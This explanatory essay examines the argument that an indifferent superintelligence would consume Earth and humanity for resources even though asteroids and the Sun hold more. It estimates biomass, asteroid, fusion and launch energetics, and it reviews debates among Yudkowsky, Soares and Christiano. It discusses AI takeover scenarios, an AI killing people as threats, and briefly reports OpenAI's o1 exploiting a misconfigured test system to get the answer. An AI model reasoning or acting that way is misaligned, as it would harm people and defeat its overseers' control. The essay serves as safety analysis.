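# Would a superintelligence destroy humanity for resources when asteroids and the Sun hold far more?

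## The "made of atoms" argument and the asteroid reply

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a sufficiently capable machine could end human life without any hostility to people, by using up the things they need to live while it pursued some other goal. The best-known wording of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The usual reply is that space is full of uninhabited rock and metal, and that the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth. On this view, a machine that could use the whole solar system would leave Earth alone.

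The "made of atoms" line comes from "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Yudkowsky (2006) had sent a draft of the chapter to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, about two years before the book came out. The line appears in a passage about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build objects atom by atom. Just before it, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. The AI he imagined already had the asteroids and went on to use everything else as well, so he was not claiming that Earth's atoms are scarce or special.

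### Superintelligence, indifference and the use of resources

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task, including engineering and strategy. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against, and can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky's chapter ends with a similar point about disease and other natural hazards. He writes that "Nature is not cruel, but indifferent", and that the victims may be unable to tell the difference.

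The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill does not determine which ends a machine pursues. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a real superintelligence is to be indifferent, and much of the later dispute is about that likelihood.

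Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could use more matter to build computers, more energy to run them faster and for longer, and spare material for backups and defences. A machine that makes paperclips has the same reasons, as does one that aims to create as many happy lives as possible. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to plan for that region and fortify it. Expansion also takes less effort as technology matures, because one successful self-copying probe can make all the others.

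Bostrom considers an agent with a modest goal, which is to have exactly 32 paperclips. It could still spend more resources checking that there are 32, then checking again, with less benefit each time. But he adds that it would continue only as long as no other action scored higher. When another check has almost no benefit, a very faint preference for something else would be enough to stop it.

Bostrom also lists agents to which the argument applies poorly. A machine that can't gather resources easily may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may find the resources already taken. So the claim that more matter and energy help with almost any large goal is strongest for a machine with mature technology and no serious opposition.

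### Joules, watts and kilograms

Comparisons between Earth and space easily mix up quantities such as energy and power. Energy is an amount, measured in joules. A forest or a tank of petrol holds a certain number of joules, and burning it releases them once. Power is a rate, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to Yudkowsky (2024) in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.6 million joules, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food. All of humanity runs on about 800 gigawatts, or 800 billion watts.

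Asteroids hold plenty of building material but supply almost no power. The reply that "the asteroids hold far more" therefore only addresses the need for matter. Anyone who makes it must also appeal to sunlight, which supplies power but no material.

Confusing amounts of energy with rates of supply also causes problems. In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Nate Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he said he had not rechecked the figure. If it is right, burning yields more energy at first, but a solar panel of the same size catches up after about ten days and keeps producing. Whether living matter is worth burning then depends on how much the machine values getting energy sooner.

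The other tool the debate needs is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Yudkowsky gives Earth's share of the Sun's light as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Anybody can check it: seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* = 6.4 million metres, and at Earth's distance *d* = 150 billion metres the sunlight has spread over a whole sphere. The share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is one part in 2.2 billion, between nine and ten orders of magnitude below the whole. With gaps of this size rough inputs do no harm. An error of a tenth in the distance would move the result by about a fifth, and nobody's conclusion would change.

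### Four questions that run together

People who say that an AI "doesn't need" Earth, and people who answer that it would take Earth anyway, are often answering different questions. There are four of them:

1. Does the AI need human or earthly resources to reach its goal?
2. Does it gain anything by taking them, on top of everything else it can take?
3. Does sparing them slow it down?
4. Would it accept that loss and that delay?

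Suppose a builder buys a plot with an old apple tree on it. He doesn't need the wood, since the timber merchant down the road has thousands of times more. But he could sell the logs for a little money, and the tree stands where the crane should go, so working around it would delay him by a week. Whether he accepts the delay depends on whether he likes the tree, whether the buyer of the house would pay extra for it, and whether the council would fine him for felling it. He may therefore cut the tree down even though he doesn't need the wood.

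A little notation shows how the questions fit together. Let *g* be the marginal gain, meaning what the AI gets from Earth's resources in addition to all the others it can take. Let *c* be the effort of taking them, *d* the loss from any delay that sparing people causes, and *v* the value to the AI of people staying alive, for whatever reason. The AI then spares people when

v > (g − c) + d.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up by sparing humanity, as a share of everything it will eventually own. Asteroids and stars make that share very small, but it stays above zero unless *c* is large enough to cancel both the gain and the delay. An AI for which *v* is exactly zero would let people die for even a trillionth of its resources, while one for which *v* is slightly above zero might spare everyone because it gives up so little. Two people can therefore agree that Earth holds a tiny share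 of the available resources and still disagree about whether the AI would spare humanity, if they assume different values of *v*.

Indifference alone does not quite set *v* to zero. A machine that doesn't value people's survival as an end in itself might still keep them alive for trade or science, or out of caution about how other powerful beings would react. Anyone arguing that it would cause extinction also has to rebut those practical reasons.

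Both the argument and the reply assume an AI that can already take what it wants. In Yudkowsky's chapter, that power comes from nanotechnology. Later writers usually describe an AI takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power against the intentions of their developers and of humanity. Comparing resources can't help estimate how likely a takeover is, because the comparison assumes one has already happened.

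The asteroid reply also leaves out that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from interfering or building a rival machine, a motive that doesn't depend on how much material asteroids hold. Bostrom separates this motive from the resource motive in a footnote, where he says that humans might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

### How the debate developed

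Both the argument and the reply are older than the famous sentence. In March 1999, in a mailing-list thread titled *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that under no conditions would he use humanity "for spare atoms", though he expected that a superintelligent version of himself might decide some matters differently. Another list member, Billy Brown, could not imagine such a mind caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) asked why not, and argued that everybody could be dead if the machine is better off with these atoms, "however slightly".

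Brown (1999) answered that moving matter in bulk would be unbearably slow for a mind running 10¹² times faster than a human one. A day of digging would feel like 2.7 billion years (calculated from his figure). He expected the machine to build its first good computer from a few cubic metres of material and then leave, perhaps for the surface of a neutron star. In the notation above, Brown was claiming that *c* is enormous because delays would feel so long to the machine. But the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light-years away, so his objection to digging applies even more strongly to the journey.

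The wording changed over the next decade and a half. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) left out atoms and wrote that human survival requires scarce resources, such as solar, chemical and nuclear energy, for which AIs may have other uses. This version is better because people would die from lack of food, sunlight or a bearable temperature long before anything had a use for the carbon in their bodies. In 2016 Yudkowsky put the point in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for the AI, because the same atoms could have become paperclips. This opportunity cost is the marginal gain the AI gives up.

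The fullest exchange followed Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, which also contained the estimate about burning the biosphere. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had an imagined questioner raise the asteroid reply. He answered that an AI need not choose between Earth and the asteroids, since it can harvest both. He limited the argument to an AI that is truly indifferent.

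Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked for quantities. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, the discussion should focus on whether it would care about people even a tiny amount, which Soares had left out. Soares replied that he had left it out on purpose, and that he thought getting an AI to care even a little was almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. Another commenter objected that the question was important because most people mind far more about being killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies.

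Soares and Christiano were closer on resources than the tone of the thread suggests. Neither claimed that an AI would need Earth or that it would gain nothing by taking it. They disagreed on the fourth question.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued against a claim he attributes to "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster) that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. He pictured an AI enclosing the Sun in collectors and being asked to leave a gap for Earth. Earth's share of the sunlight is equivalent to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. Yudkowsky insisted that he was refuting only the step from "space is large" to "people are safe", not ruling out that an AI might have some other reason to spare them. He added that an AI that wanted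 to keep people alive could do so on 800 gigawatts, which does not require a large solar system.

The essay also considers whether a superintelligence would want all that sunlight in the first place. Yudkowsky's main example is a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to restart the target, and read out the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but weak evidence that a machine would keep gathering resources after the task was finished. For that step, the essay relies on theory and on commercial pressure, since a company whose AI was content with very little would build another.

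In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, adds that a machine with many goals will keep seeking resources if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied. It compares humans to chimpanzees. People already have plenty of land, and many of them are fond of chimpanzees, but they still destroy chimpanzee habitat because they can take new land and keep what they have. The supplement concedes that an AI would not have to give up very much to leave humanity alone, but it would have to give up something, so it would need a reason.

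In the same year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published estimates of how many people would die in an AI takeover.

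## What people, the biosphere, Earth, the asteroids and the Sun contain

Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. That share depends heavily on which resource the AI is short of. Earth, the largest rocky body in the solar system, catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light but makes up about 48% of the combined mass of the rocky planets, moons and asteroids. An AI that needed only energy would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, but one that needed rock and metal would give up nearly half of that material.

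The table lists the main stores of matter and energy. The last column shows how long the whole Sun takes to emit as much energy as each store holds.

| | Mass (kg) | Stored energy (J) | Power supplied (W) | Same energy as solar output over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | – | a hundred-millionth of a second |
| Biosphere | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (dry) | 2 × 10²² | – | 50 millionths of a second |
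| Oceans, heavy hydrogen only | 1.4 × 10²¹ (all water) | 1.7 × 10³¹ | – | 12 hours |
| Oceans, all hydrogen | 1.4 × 10²¹ (all water) | 1 × 10³⁵ | – | 8 years |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | mainly the oceans' hydrogen | – | as for the oceans |
| Asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10²¹ | no good estimate | – | – |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | no good estimate | – | – |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | – | – | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | – |
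| The Sun | 2 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | 76 billion years |

Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, took the planets' masses from a model of planetary motions built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Sun's mass comes from NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*. Its power output comes from IAU (2015), a resolution of the International Astronomical Union, which derives the figure from the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre. Multiplying that strength by the area of Earth's disc gives the sunlight reaching Earth. The mass of the oceans and the energy in dry plant matter, about 18 million joules per kilogram, are textbook values. The steps below calculate the stored energies from these inputs.

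### Human bodies and the rest of life

The best census of living matter, *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), combines hundreds of studies of everything from forests to deep-sea microbes. It measures living matter by its carbon because the water content of organisms varies so much. All life together holds about 550 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, of which plants hold 450 and people 0.06. A machine that wanted carbon from living things would find 7,500 times as much in plants as in people.

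Carbon is about 15% of an animal's living weight. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, a study of animal numbers, explains that 70% of the body is water and half of the rest is carbon. Dividing the 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon in humans by 0.15 gives 0.4 gigatonnes, or 4 × 10¹¹ kg, for all human bodies. A head count gives the same total if eight billion people weigh 50 kg each, the average that Bar-On and colleagues use for adults and children together.

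The energy figure has an odder origin. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* adds up the fat and protein in every part of an average man's body. It arrives at 143,771 kilocalories for a man of 66 kg, enough to feed someone on 2,000 kilocalories a day for about 72 days. Per kilogram, that is 9.1 million joules. For everybody alive,

4 × 10¹¹ kg × 9.1 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ J,

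and the Sun puts out that much in

3.6 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ 3.83 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 10⁻⁸ s.

The figure is slightly too high because small children contain less fat and protein per kilogram than adults, but correcting it would hardly change the estimate of a hundred-millionth of a second.

Human bodies would be a poor source of energy even for a machine that stays on Earth. Every 21 seconds, Earth receives as much energy from sunlight as all human bodies contain. Boiling off the water in the bodies would use about a fifth of their energy. An indifferent machine would still come out slightly ahead if it could collect them with almost no effort. But anyone who expects a machine to kill people for their energy has to assume it would go to some trouble for this small gain.

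The same steps work for the biosphere. Bar-On and colleagues double the carbon to get dry mass, which gives 1,100 gigatonnes, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. At 18 million joules per kilogram,

1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg × 1.8 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J,

2 × 10²² J ÷ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 115,000 s,

which is about 32 hours of the sunlight reaching Earth. Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty of their total at a factor of 1.7 either way, so the answer could be anywhere from 19 to 54 hours. Some of the fuel would also be hard to get at. About 15% of living matter consists of microbes deep underground or under the seabed.

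The energy stored in all the world's forests amounts to only a day or two of sunlight. Plants keep a small part of the light that hits them, and rot and fire release most of what they keep. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) describes Earth as a battery that photosynthesis charges slowly. The paper counts fossil fuels as part of that battery, but the table leaves them out. Even if coal, oil and gas held 20 times as much energy as everything alive, they would add less than a month of sunlight.

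### Soares's square metre

The census also lets us check the tenfold figure for burning a square metre of the biosphere, which Soares quoted from memory in *But why would the AI kill us?*.

A surface facing the Sun at the top of Earth's atmosphere receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. The average over the whole globe is lower because half the planet is always dark and most of the lit half faces the Sun at a slant. *Solar Radiation at Earth*, from Windows to the Universe, explains that a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius, so the average is a quarter of the head-on value, or about 340 watts per square metre. This adds up to 29 million joules per square metre per day. Clouds and air stop roughly half of this sunlight before it reaches the ground.

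| | Dry biomass (kg/m²) | Energy if burned (million J/m²) | Days of sunlight above the atmosphere | Days of sunlight at the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole globe | 2.2 | 39 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Land | 6.4 | 114 | 4 | 8 |
| Ocean | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Soares's memory was accurate enough for land. The ratio is 4 against sunlight above the atmosphere and 8 against sunlight at the ground. It rises to about 13 when both are converted to electricity, since a power station converts perhaps a third of the heat and a solar panel about a fifth of the light. For the average square metre of the globe, the claim fails by a factor of four to eight when heat is compared directly with light. This is because oceans cover 71% of the surface but hold only 6 of the 550 gigatonnes. The living things in a square metre of sea contain about as much energy as it receives in half an hour of sunlight.

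Commenters under the post disagreed about how much the figure matters. One pointed out that a square metre of forest holds more energy than a day of sunshine delivers only because it has stored sunlight for so long, and that it can be burned only once. Another replied that the machine might as well burn the forest for the early boost and then put solar panels on the cleared ground. Both are right, but on the figures above the boost equals about a week of the panels' output. A machine that laid the panels without burning anything would lose only that week's output, and it would lose nothing if it built them in a desert.

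### What the asteroids have more of

The asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter has far more mass than all living things but far less than Earth. People who reply that "the asteroids hold far more" rarely specify which comparison they mean. The belt weighs about six billion times as much as all human bodies. It weighs two million times as much as the dry matter of all living things, or about a million times as much as living things with their water included. Its mass is only 1/2,500 of Earth's.

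The belt's mass is well known because its gravity disturbs the orbits of Mars and the other inner planets. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, estimated the masses of the 301 largest asteroids separately, modelled the rest as a ring, and fitted the whole to observed positions of planets and spacecraft. They got 12.04 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's mass, or 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, with an error of less than 1%. Menichella uses the same figure but allows a more cautious 20% either way. A claim that is wrong by a factor of 2,500 falls far outside both margins.

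If all the asteroids in the belt were spread evenly over Earth's surface at the density of ordinary crust, they would form a layer about 1.7 km thick. Their total mass is less than twice that of the oceans, and the Moon's is about 31 times theirs. According to Menichella's inventory, the belt probably began with 150 to 250 times its present mass, and Jupiter's gravity threw nearly all of it out.

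The remaining mass is also concentrated in a few bodies. Ceres, the largest in the belt, has 39% of it, and the four largest together have 62%. Pitjeva and Pitjev estimate that small bodies and dust make up about 4.5% of the total. That is still around 100,000 times the mass of all living things, so a machine that only wanted more matter than the biosphere holds could get it from the small bodies and dust alone.

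The reply would be stronger if it were about bodies outside the asteroid belt. Mercury has 138 times the belt's mass but only an eighteenth of Earth's. The four giant planets make up 96% of the mass orbiting the Sun, and Jupiter alone has 318 times Earth's mass, but they are mostly gas or ice. Much farther out, the Oort cloud, a vast shell of comets, may hold around ten Earth masses. Nobody has measured it directly, and Menichella's estimate ranges from one Earth mass to a hundred.

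How much a machine would give up by sparing Earth depends on which other resources it counts. Earth is about 0.2% of all the mass circling the Sun, which is small but not negligible. It is nearly half of the rock, metal and ice in the planets with solid surfaces, the moons and the asteroids. Both shares are far larger than a billionth. Christiano's range makes sense for the sunlight needed to keep people alive, or for a machine that expects to own other stars, but not for the whole planet as building material within this solar system.

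### Accessible metals and water

Total mass overstates what a miner could use at first. Geologists usually estimate that iron makes up about a third of Earth's mass, or some 800 times the mass of the entire asteroid belt. But most of that iron is in the core, under 2,900 km of rock. The top kilometre of rock under dry land has a mass of about 4 × 10²⁰ kg. If 5% of it is iron, a typical value for the crust, it contains 2 × 10¹⁹ kg of iron, enough for ten million years of steelmaking at the present rate of roughly two billion tonnes a year.

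The asteroid reply is partly right, because the belt probably contains more iron than any mine on Earth could reach, even though the planet as a whole contains far more. Judging by meteorites, roughly a fifth of the asteroids' mass is iron, which would put nearly 5 × 10²⁰ kg in the belt, about 24 times as much as in that top kilometre of land. Some of it is already metal and needs no smelting. These figures are rough, since few spacecraft have sampled an asteroid and meteorites are a biased sample.

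Earth has more water than the asteroid belt. Ceres, the belt's largest single supply, is commonly estimated to be a quarter water ice, which would be 2.3 × 10²⁰ kg, or a sixth as much water as the oceans hold. The oceans contain five billion times as much water as all human bodies, so a machine seeking water would have no use for people but might well use the oceans.

None of this counts the cost of transport, which can make a poorer deposit the better one to start with.

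### Taking Earth apart

Much of Earth's mass is out of reach because of the planet's own gravity. To use all of it, a machine would have to lift each layer away against the pull of everything still below. The total energy needed is the gravitational binding energy. For a ball of mass *M* and radius *R* with the same density throughout, it is

U = 3GM² / 5R,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. With the mass and mean radius in physics.info's *Astronomical Data*, 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg and 6,371 km, the result is 2.2 × 10³² joules.

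Earth is denser in the middle, which makes it somewhat harder to take apart than a uniform ball. In the same data, Earth's moment of inertia constant, a measure of how its mass is distributed, is 0.33, compared with 0.4 for a uniform ball. Allowing for the dense core brings the energy needed to about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which the Sun puts out in seven and a half days.

A machine could take Earth apart in a week only if it had already captured the Sun's entire output. With only the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would need more than 40 million years. The planet as a whole, and especially its core, is therefore not an early source of material for a solar-powered machine. But the surface, where people live, could be. A machine could strip the top kilometre and kill everyone while leaving more than 99.9% of the planet's mass in place.

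Mercury is much easier to dismantle. The same formula gives 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or 78 minutes of solar output. Dismantling Mercury takes about 5 million joules per kilogram obtained. Earth takes about 42 million, more than twice what burning a kilogram of dry wood releases, and Ceres would take less than 100,000. These minimums assume perfect machinery and leave out the energy for cutting and melting rock, but accounting for these is unlikely to change the order. A machine that chose planets by the energy required would dismantle Mercury long before Earth.

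### Fusion fuel in the sea

Burning, the only way of using Earth's stored energy considered so far, rearranges the electrons that hold atoms together. Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms and releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram. Seawater would therefore be the most valuable fuel on Earth for a machine that had mastered fusion.

The easier fuel in seawater is deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, which comes to 0.035 grams per litre of water. If a reactor burned it completely, including the intermediate products, a litre of seawater would yield 12 billion joules, as much as about 350 litres of petrol. For all the oceans,

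1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁶ kg of deuterium,

4.9 × 10¹⁶ kg × 3.45 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 1.7 × 10³¹ J.

This is more than 800 million times the energy in the biosphere. It equals three million years of the sunlight reaching Earth, but only twelve hours of the Sun's full output. No power station runs on fusion yet, and extracting the deuterium would use some of the energy. But people usually assume a superintelligence would have mature technology, and it is hard to argue that it could build machines to enclose the Sun but not a working fusion reactor.

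The speed at which a machine could use deuterium matters more than the total energy the fuel holds. A solar-powered industry on Earth can't use more than 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts unless it brings in power from space. Deuterium fusion isn't bound by that limit. With enough reactors and some way to get rid of the heat, a machine could use the deuterium equivalent of three million years of sunlight in a thousand years.

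Ordinary hydrogen would be a far larger store of energy than deuterium. Online Astronomy eText's *The Sun* puts the Sun's hydrogen consumption at 600 million tonnes per second, one and a half times the mass of all human bodies. Dividing the Sun's output by that rate gives 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of hydrogen. The oceans contain about 1.6 × 10²⁰ kg of hydrogen, so fusing all of it would release 10³⁵ joules. That is eight years of solar output and 400 times the energy needed to dismantle Earth. Fusing only the oceans' deuterium would release about a fifteenth of the energy needed to dismantle Earth.

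But ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly. Averaged over its whole mass, the Sun produces a fifth of a milliwatt per kilogram, while a human body gives off about two watts per kilogram. The Sun shines so brightly only because it is so big. Nobody knows how to build a compact reactor that fuses the same fuel faster, so the larger figure is a physical upper limit that even a superintelligence might never approach.

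Hydrogen is also plentiful beyond Earth. It makes up about three-quarters of Jupiter's mass by the usual estimate, which would give the planet about nine million times as much hydrogen as Earth's oceans. Any ice on Ceres would contain some too. The oceans' advantage is that they are next to where a machine built by people would put its first factories.

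## Why nearby resources may be taken first

Miners usually start with the deposit that will give them a return soonest, which is rarely the largest. For machines built on Earth, the quickest return would usually come from something on Earth, so they could use resources here first even though the asteroids and the Sun hold far more.

### Harvesting both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI can harvest both Earth and space, because the biosphere is worth harvesting if it holds more energy than the AI would spend getting at it. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 18 million joules when burned, while felling, hauling and drying it takes perhaps 3 million. An AI that already had solar panels all around the Sun would still gain energy by burning a forest.

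But energy isn't the only cost. A robot that spends an hour cutting trees can't spend the same hour laying solar panels, and somebody or something has to plan and supervise the cutting. Let *g* and *c* again be the gain from a resource and the cost of taking it, with *c* now counting only energy and material. Let *t* be the machine-hours the work occupies, and λ what one machine-hour would earn in the best alternative job. An AI with machines to spare takes every resource for which g > c. An AI that is short of machines takes only those for which

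g > c + λt.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano accepted that burning the biosphere would let an AI develop slightly faster, but called the gain a "rounding error" compared with the slowdown from keeping Earth livable.

In another online discussion, one participant asked whether the others picked up every penny they passed. Most people don't, because they can do only one thing at a time and have better things to do. A machine that can copy itself could build a copy just to collect pennies, and would do so if the pennies paid for the copy. So a shortage of machines mostly delays the small harvests. While the machines are multiplying quickly, λ is high, because an hour spent building machines also increases what can be built later. Once growth slows, λ falls towards the resources needed to build and run one more machine, and Soares's rule becomes nearly right.

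The delay doesn't protect anything that is in the way, like the builder's apple tree.

### What access costs

Gravity makes it expensive to move material from Earth into space. Lifting one kilogram from the surface until it escapes completely takes

GM / R ≈ 63 million joules,

where *M* and *R* are Earth's mass and radius. The average for taking the whole planet apart is lower, at 42 million, because the pull weakens as the planet shrinks. The table sets the cost of escape beside some ordinary industrial work, using rough textbook values.

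| Task | Energy (million J/kg) |
|---|---|
| Taking the salt out of seawater | 0.01 |
| Crushing and grinding rock | 0.1 |
| Felling, hauling and drying wood | 3 |
| Making steel from ore | 20 |
| Making aluminium from ore | 200 |
| Lifting material off a 20-metre asteroid | almost nothing |
| Lifting material off the Moon | 2.8 |
| Lifting material off Earth, in theory | 63 |
| Sending material towards Mars on a Falcon 9 | 1,700 |

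The last figure is calculated for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which burns about 155 tonnes of kerosene, releasing 43 million joules per kilogram, and can send about 4 tonnes to Mars if SpaceX doesn't recover the rocket. The energy used per kilogram of payload is 27 times the theoretical minimum for leaving Earth, mainly because a rocket burns most of its fuel lifting the rest. In theory, though, lifting a kilogram of aluminium into space takes less than a third of the energy used to make it.

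Distant resources take longer to reach. China's Tianwen-2 probe took about 400 days to reach 2016 HO3, an asteroid that stays close to Earth, according to International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa*. The most fuel-efficient route to the main asteroid belt takes about 15 months, and NASA's Dawn probe, with its weak but efficient engines, took nearly four years to reach the asteroid Vesta. Sunlight in the belt is also about a seventh as strong as at Earth's distance from the Sun.

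A superintelligence could build faster ships, but they would need far more energy. Reaching the asteroid belt in a month would mean averaging about 95 km per second. Each kilogram would need 4.5 billion joules to reach that speed, 70 times the energy needed to leave Earth, and the ship would then have to brake. The Moon is only three days away with present rockets, so a machine that needed material quickly would probably go there before any asteroid.

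### How soon a solar panel repays its launch

Take one square metre of solar array that weighs 5 kg, converts 20% of the light into electricity, and orbits the Sun at Earth's distance. The theoretical launch energy is

5 kg × 63 million J/kg = 315 million J,

and the array produces

1,361 W × 0.20 = 272 W.

Dividing the first by the second gives 1.16 million seconds, or 13 days. After about two weeks, everything the panel produces is profit.

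Real rockets and factories make the wait longer. An ordinary silicon solar panel takes about 3 billion joules per square metre to manufacture. A discarded Falcon 9 is about 30 tonnes of hardware, and if all of it took as much energy per kilogram to make as aluminium, building the rocket would take nearly as much energy as its fuel contains.

| What the panel has to repay | Energy (billion J/m²) | Time needed |
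|---|---|---|
| Theoretical launch energy | 0.3 | 13 days |
| Falcon 9 fuel | 8.3 | 1 year |
| Fuel and manufacture of the panel | 11 | 16 months |
| Fuel, panel and discarded rocket | 19 | 26 months |
| Panel in a desert, with no launch | 3 | 21 months |

The energy needed to put solar panels in space is a weak reason for a machine to stay on Earth. Even if SpaceX throws away every rocket, the panel in space makes up for the energy used to build and launch it almost as quickly as the one in the desert makes up for the energy used to build it. The panel in space has no night or clouds, so it produces about five times as much energy. These times are optimistic because panels that can survive in space take more energy to make than ordinary ones, but a reusable rocket would shorten them again.

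The number of rockets is a much tighter limit. SpaceX carried 1,517 tonnes to orbit on 113 launches in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026). If all of that cargo had been 5-kg panels, they would have covered a third of a square kilometre and produced 83 megawatts. The roughly 600 gigawatts of new panels installed on the ground in 2024 produce several hundred times as much power, even after allowing for night and cloud.

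### The first factories are on Earth

A superintelligence could build more rockets, but it would have to build them with Earth's metal, factories and electricity. All chip factories are on Earth too. An AI that wanted to leave as soon as possible would therefore begin by using more of Earth's resources.

A superintelligence would also need people at first. A reader commenting on a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that a power-seeking AI needs Earth to stay hospitable to humans for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. While people repair the power lines and drive the ore trucks, killing them would stop the AI's own factories, but this protection would end once robots could do the same jobs.

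In the discussion where the pennies came up, participants argued at length about whether a machine would go to space early. One said that everybody knows the asteroid belt holds more than Earth's mines, yet people still dig strip mines in Australia. Another replied that biology keeps people here, whereas a machine could ride up on a satellite. The first answered that strip mining would be easier for a machine too. Even if machines can go to space more easily than people can, mining in Australia may still be easier for them than mining in space.

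The first participant was right about the logic, and experience supports him, since every mission to an asteroid so far has flown without a crew. Tportal's Croatian report *Nastavak svemirske utrke* recounts that Japan and the United States had already brought back samples before the Chinese mission. Together these samples weigh about 127 grams, while Australia mines roughly 900 million tonnes of iron ore a year, or nearly 30 tonnes every second. Flying without astronauts removes the need for air, food and a return trip for the crew, but the launch and the distance remain, and there is still no factory at the destination.

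The comparison is weaker for a machine that wants to build in space. Asteroid iron can't compete with Australian iron in Australian ports, but using Australian iron in orbit requires launching it from Earth. The first participant also expected machines to use up most of Earth before space became the cheaper source, leaving too little for people to live on. But the switch depends on when the first mines and factories in space start working, not on how much ore is left in the ground, so it could happen while Earth's deposits are still nearly full.

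Even then, another participant noted, the machine could go to space without leaving Earth, and doing so need not take anything away from mining here. That holds once there are enough machines for both.

### Space industry at the end of 2026

China's Tianwen-2 probe collected its first samples from the asteroid 2016 HO3 on 5 December 2026. Global Times' *China's Tianwen-2 probe successfully conducts first asteroid sampling operation*, drawing on material from China's space agency, describes the asteroid as the smallest body that any mission has tried to sample. It is about 20 metres across and has a complicated spin, which the probe had to match before touching down. News' *China's Tianwen-2 probe collects samples in 1st asteroid sampling operation* (2026) reports that the probe will begin its return in April 2027 and deliver the samples by the end of that year, completing a round trip of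 about two and a half years.

Companies that hope to mine asteroids have achieved less. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) describes two missions by the Californian start-up AstroForge. The first reached Earth orbit in 2023 but could not switch on its refining equipment. The second left for an asteroid in February 2025 and was lost after the company had trouble contacting it. A third, DeepSpace-2, is meant to meet an asteroid. AstroForge's website gives its launch date as both late 2026 and 2027.

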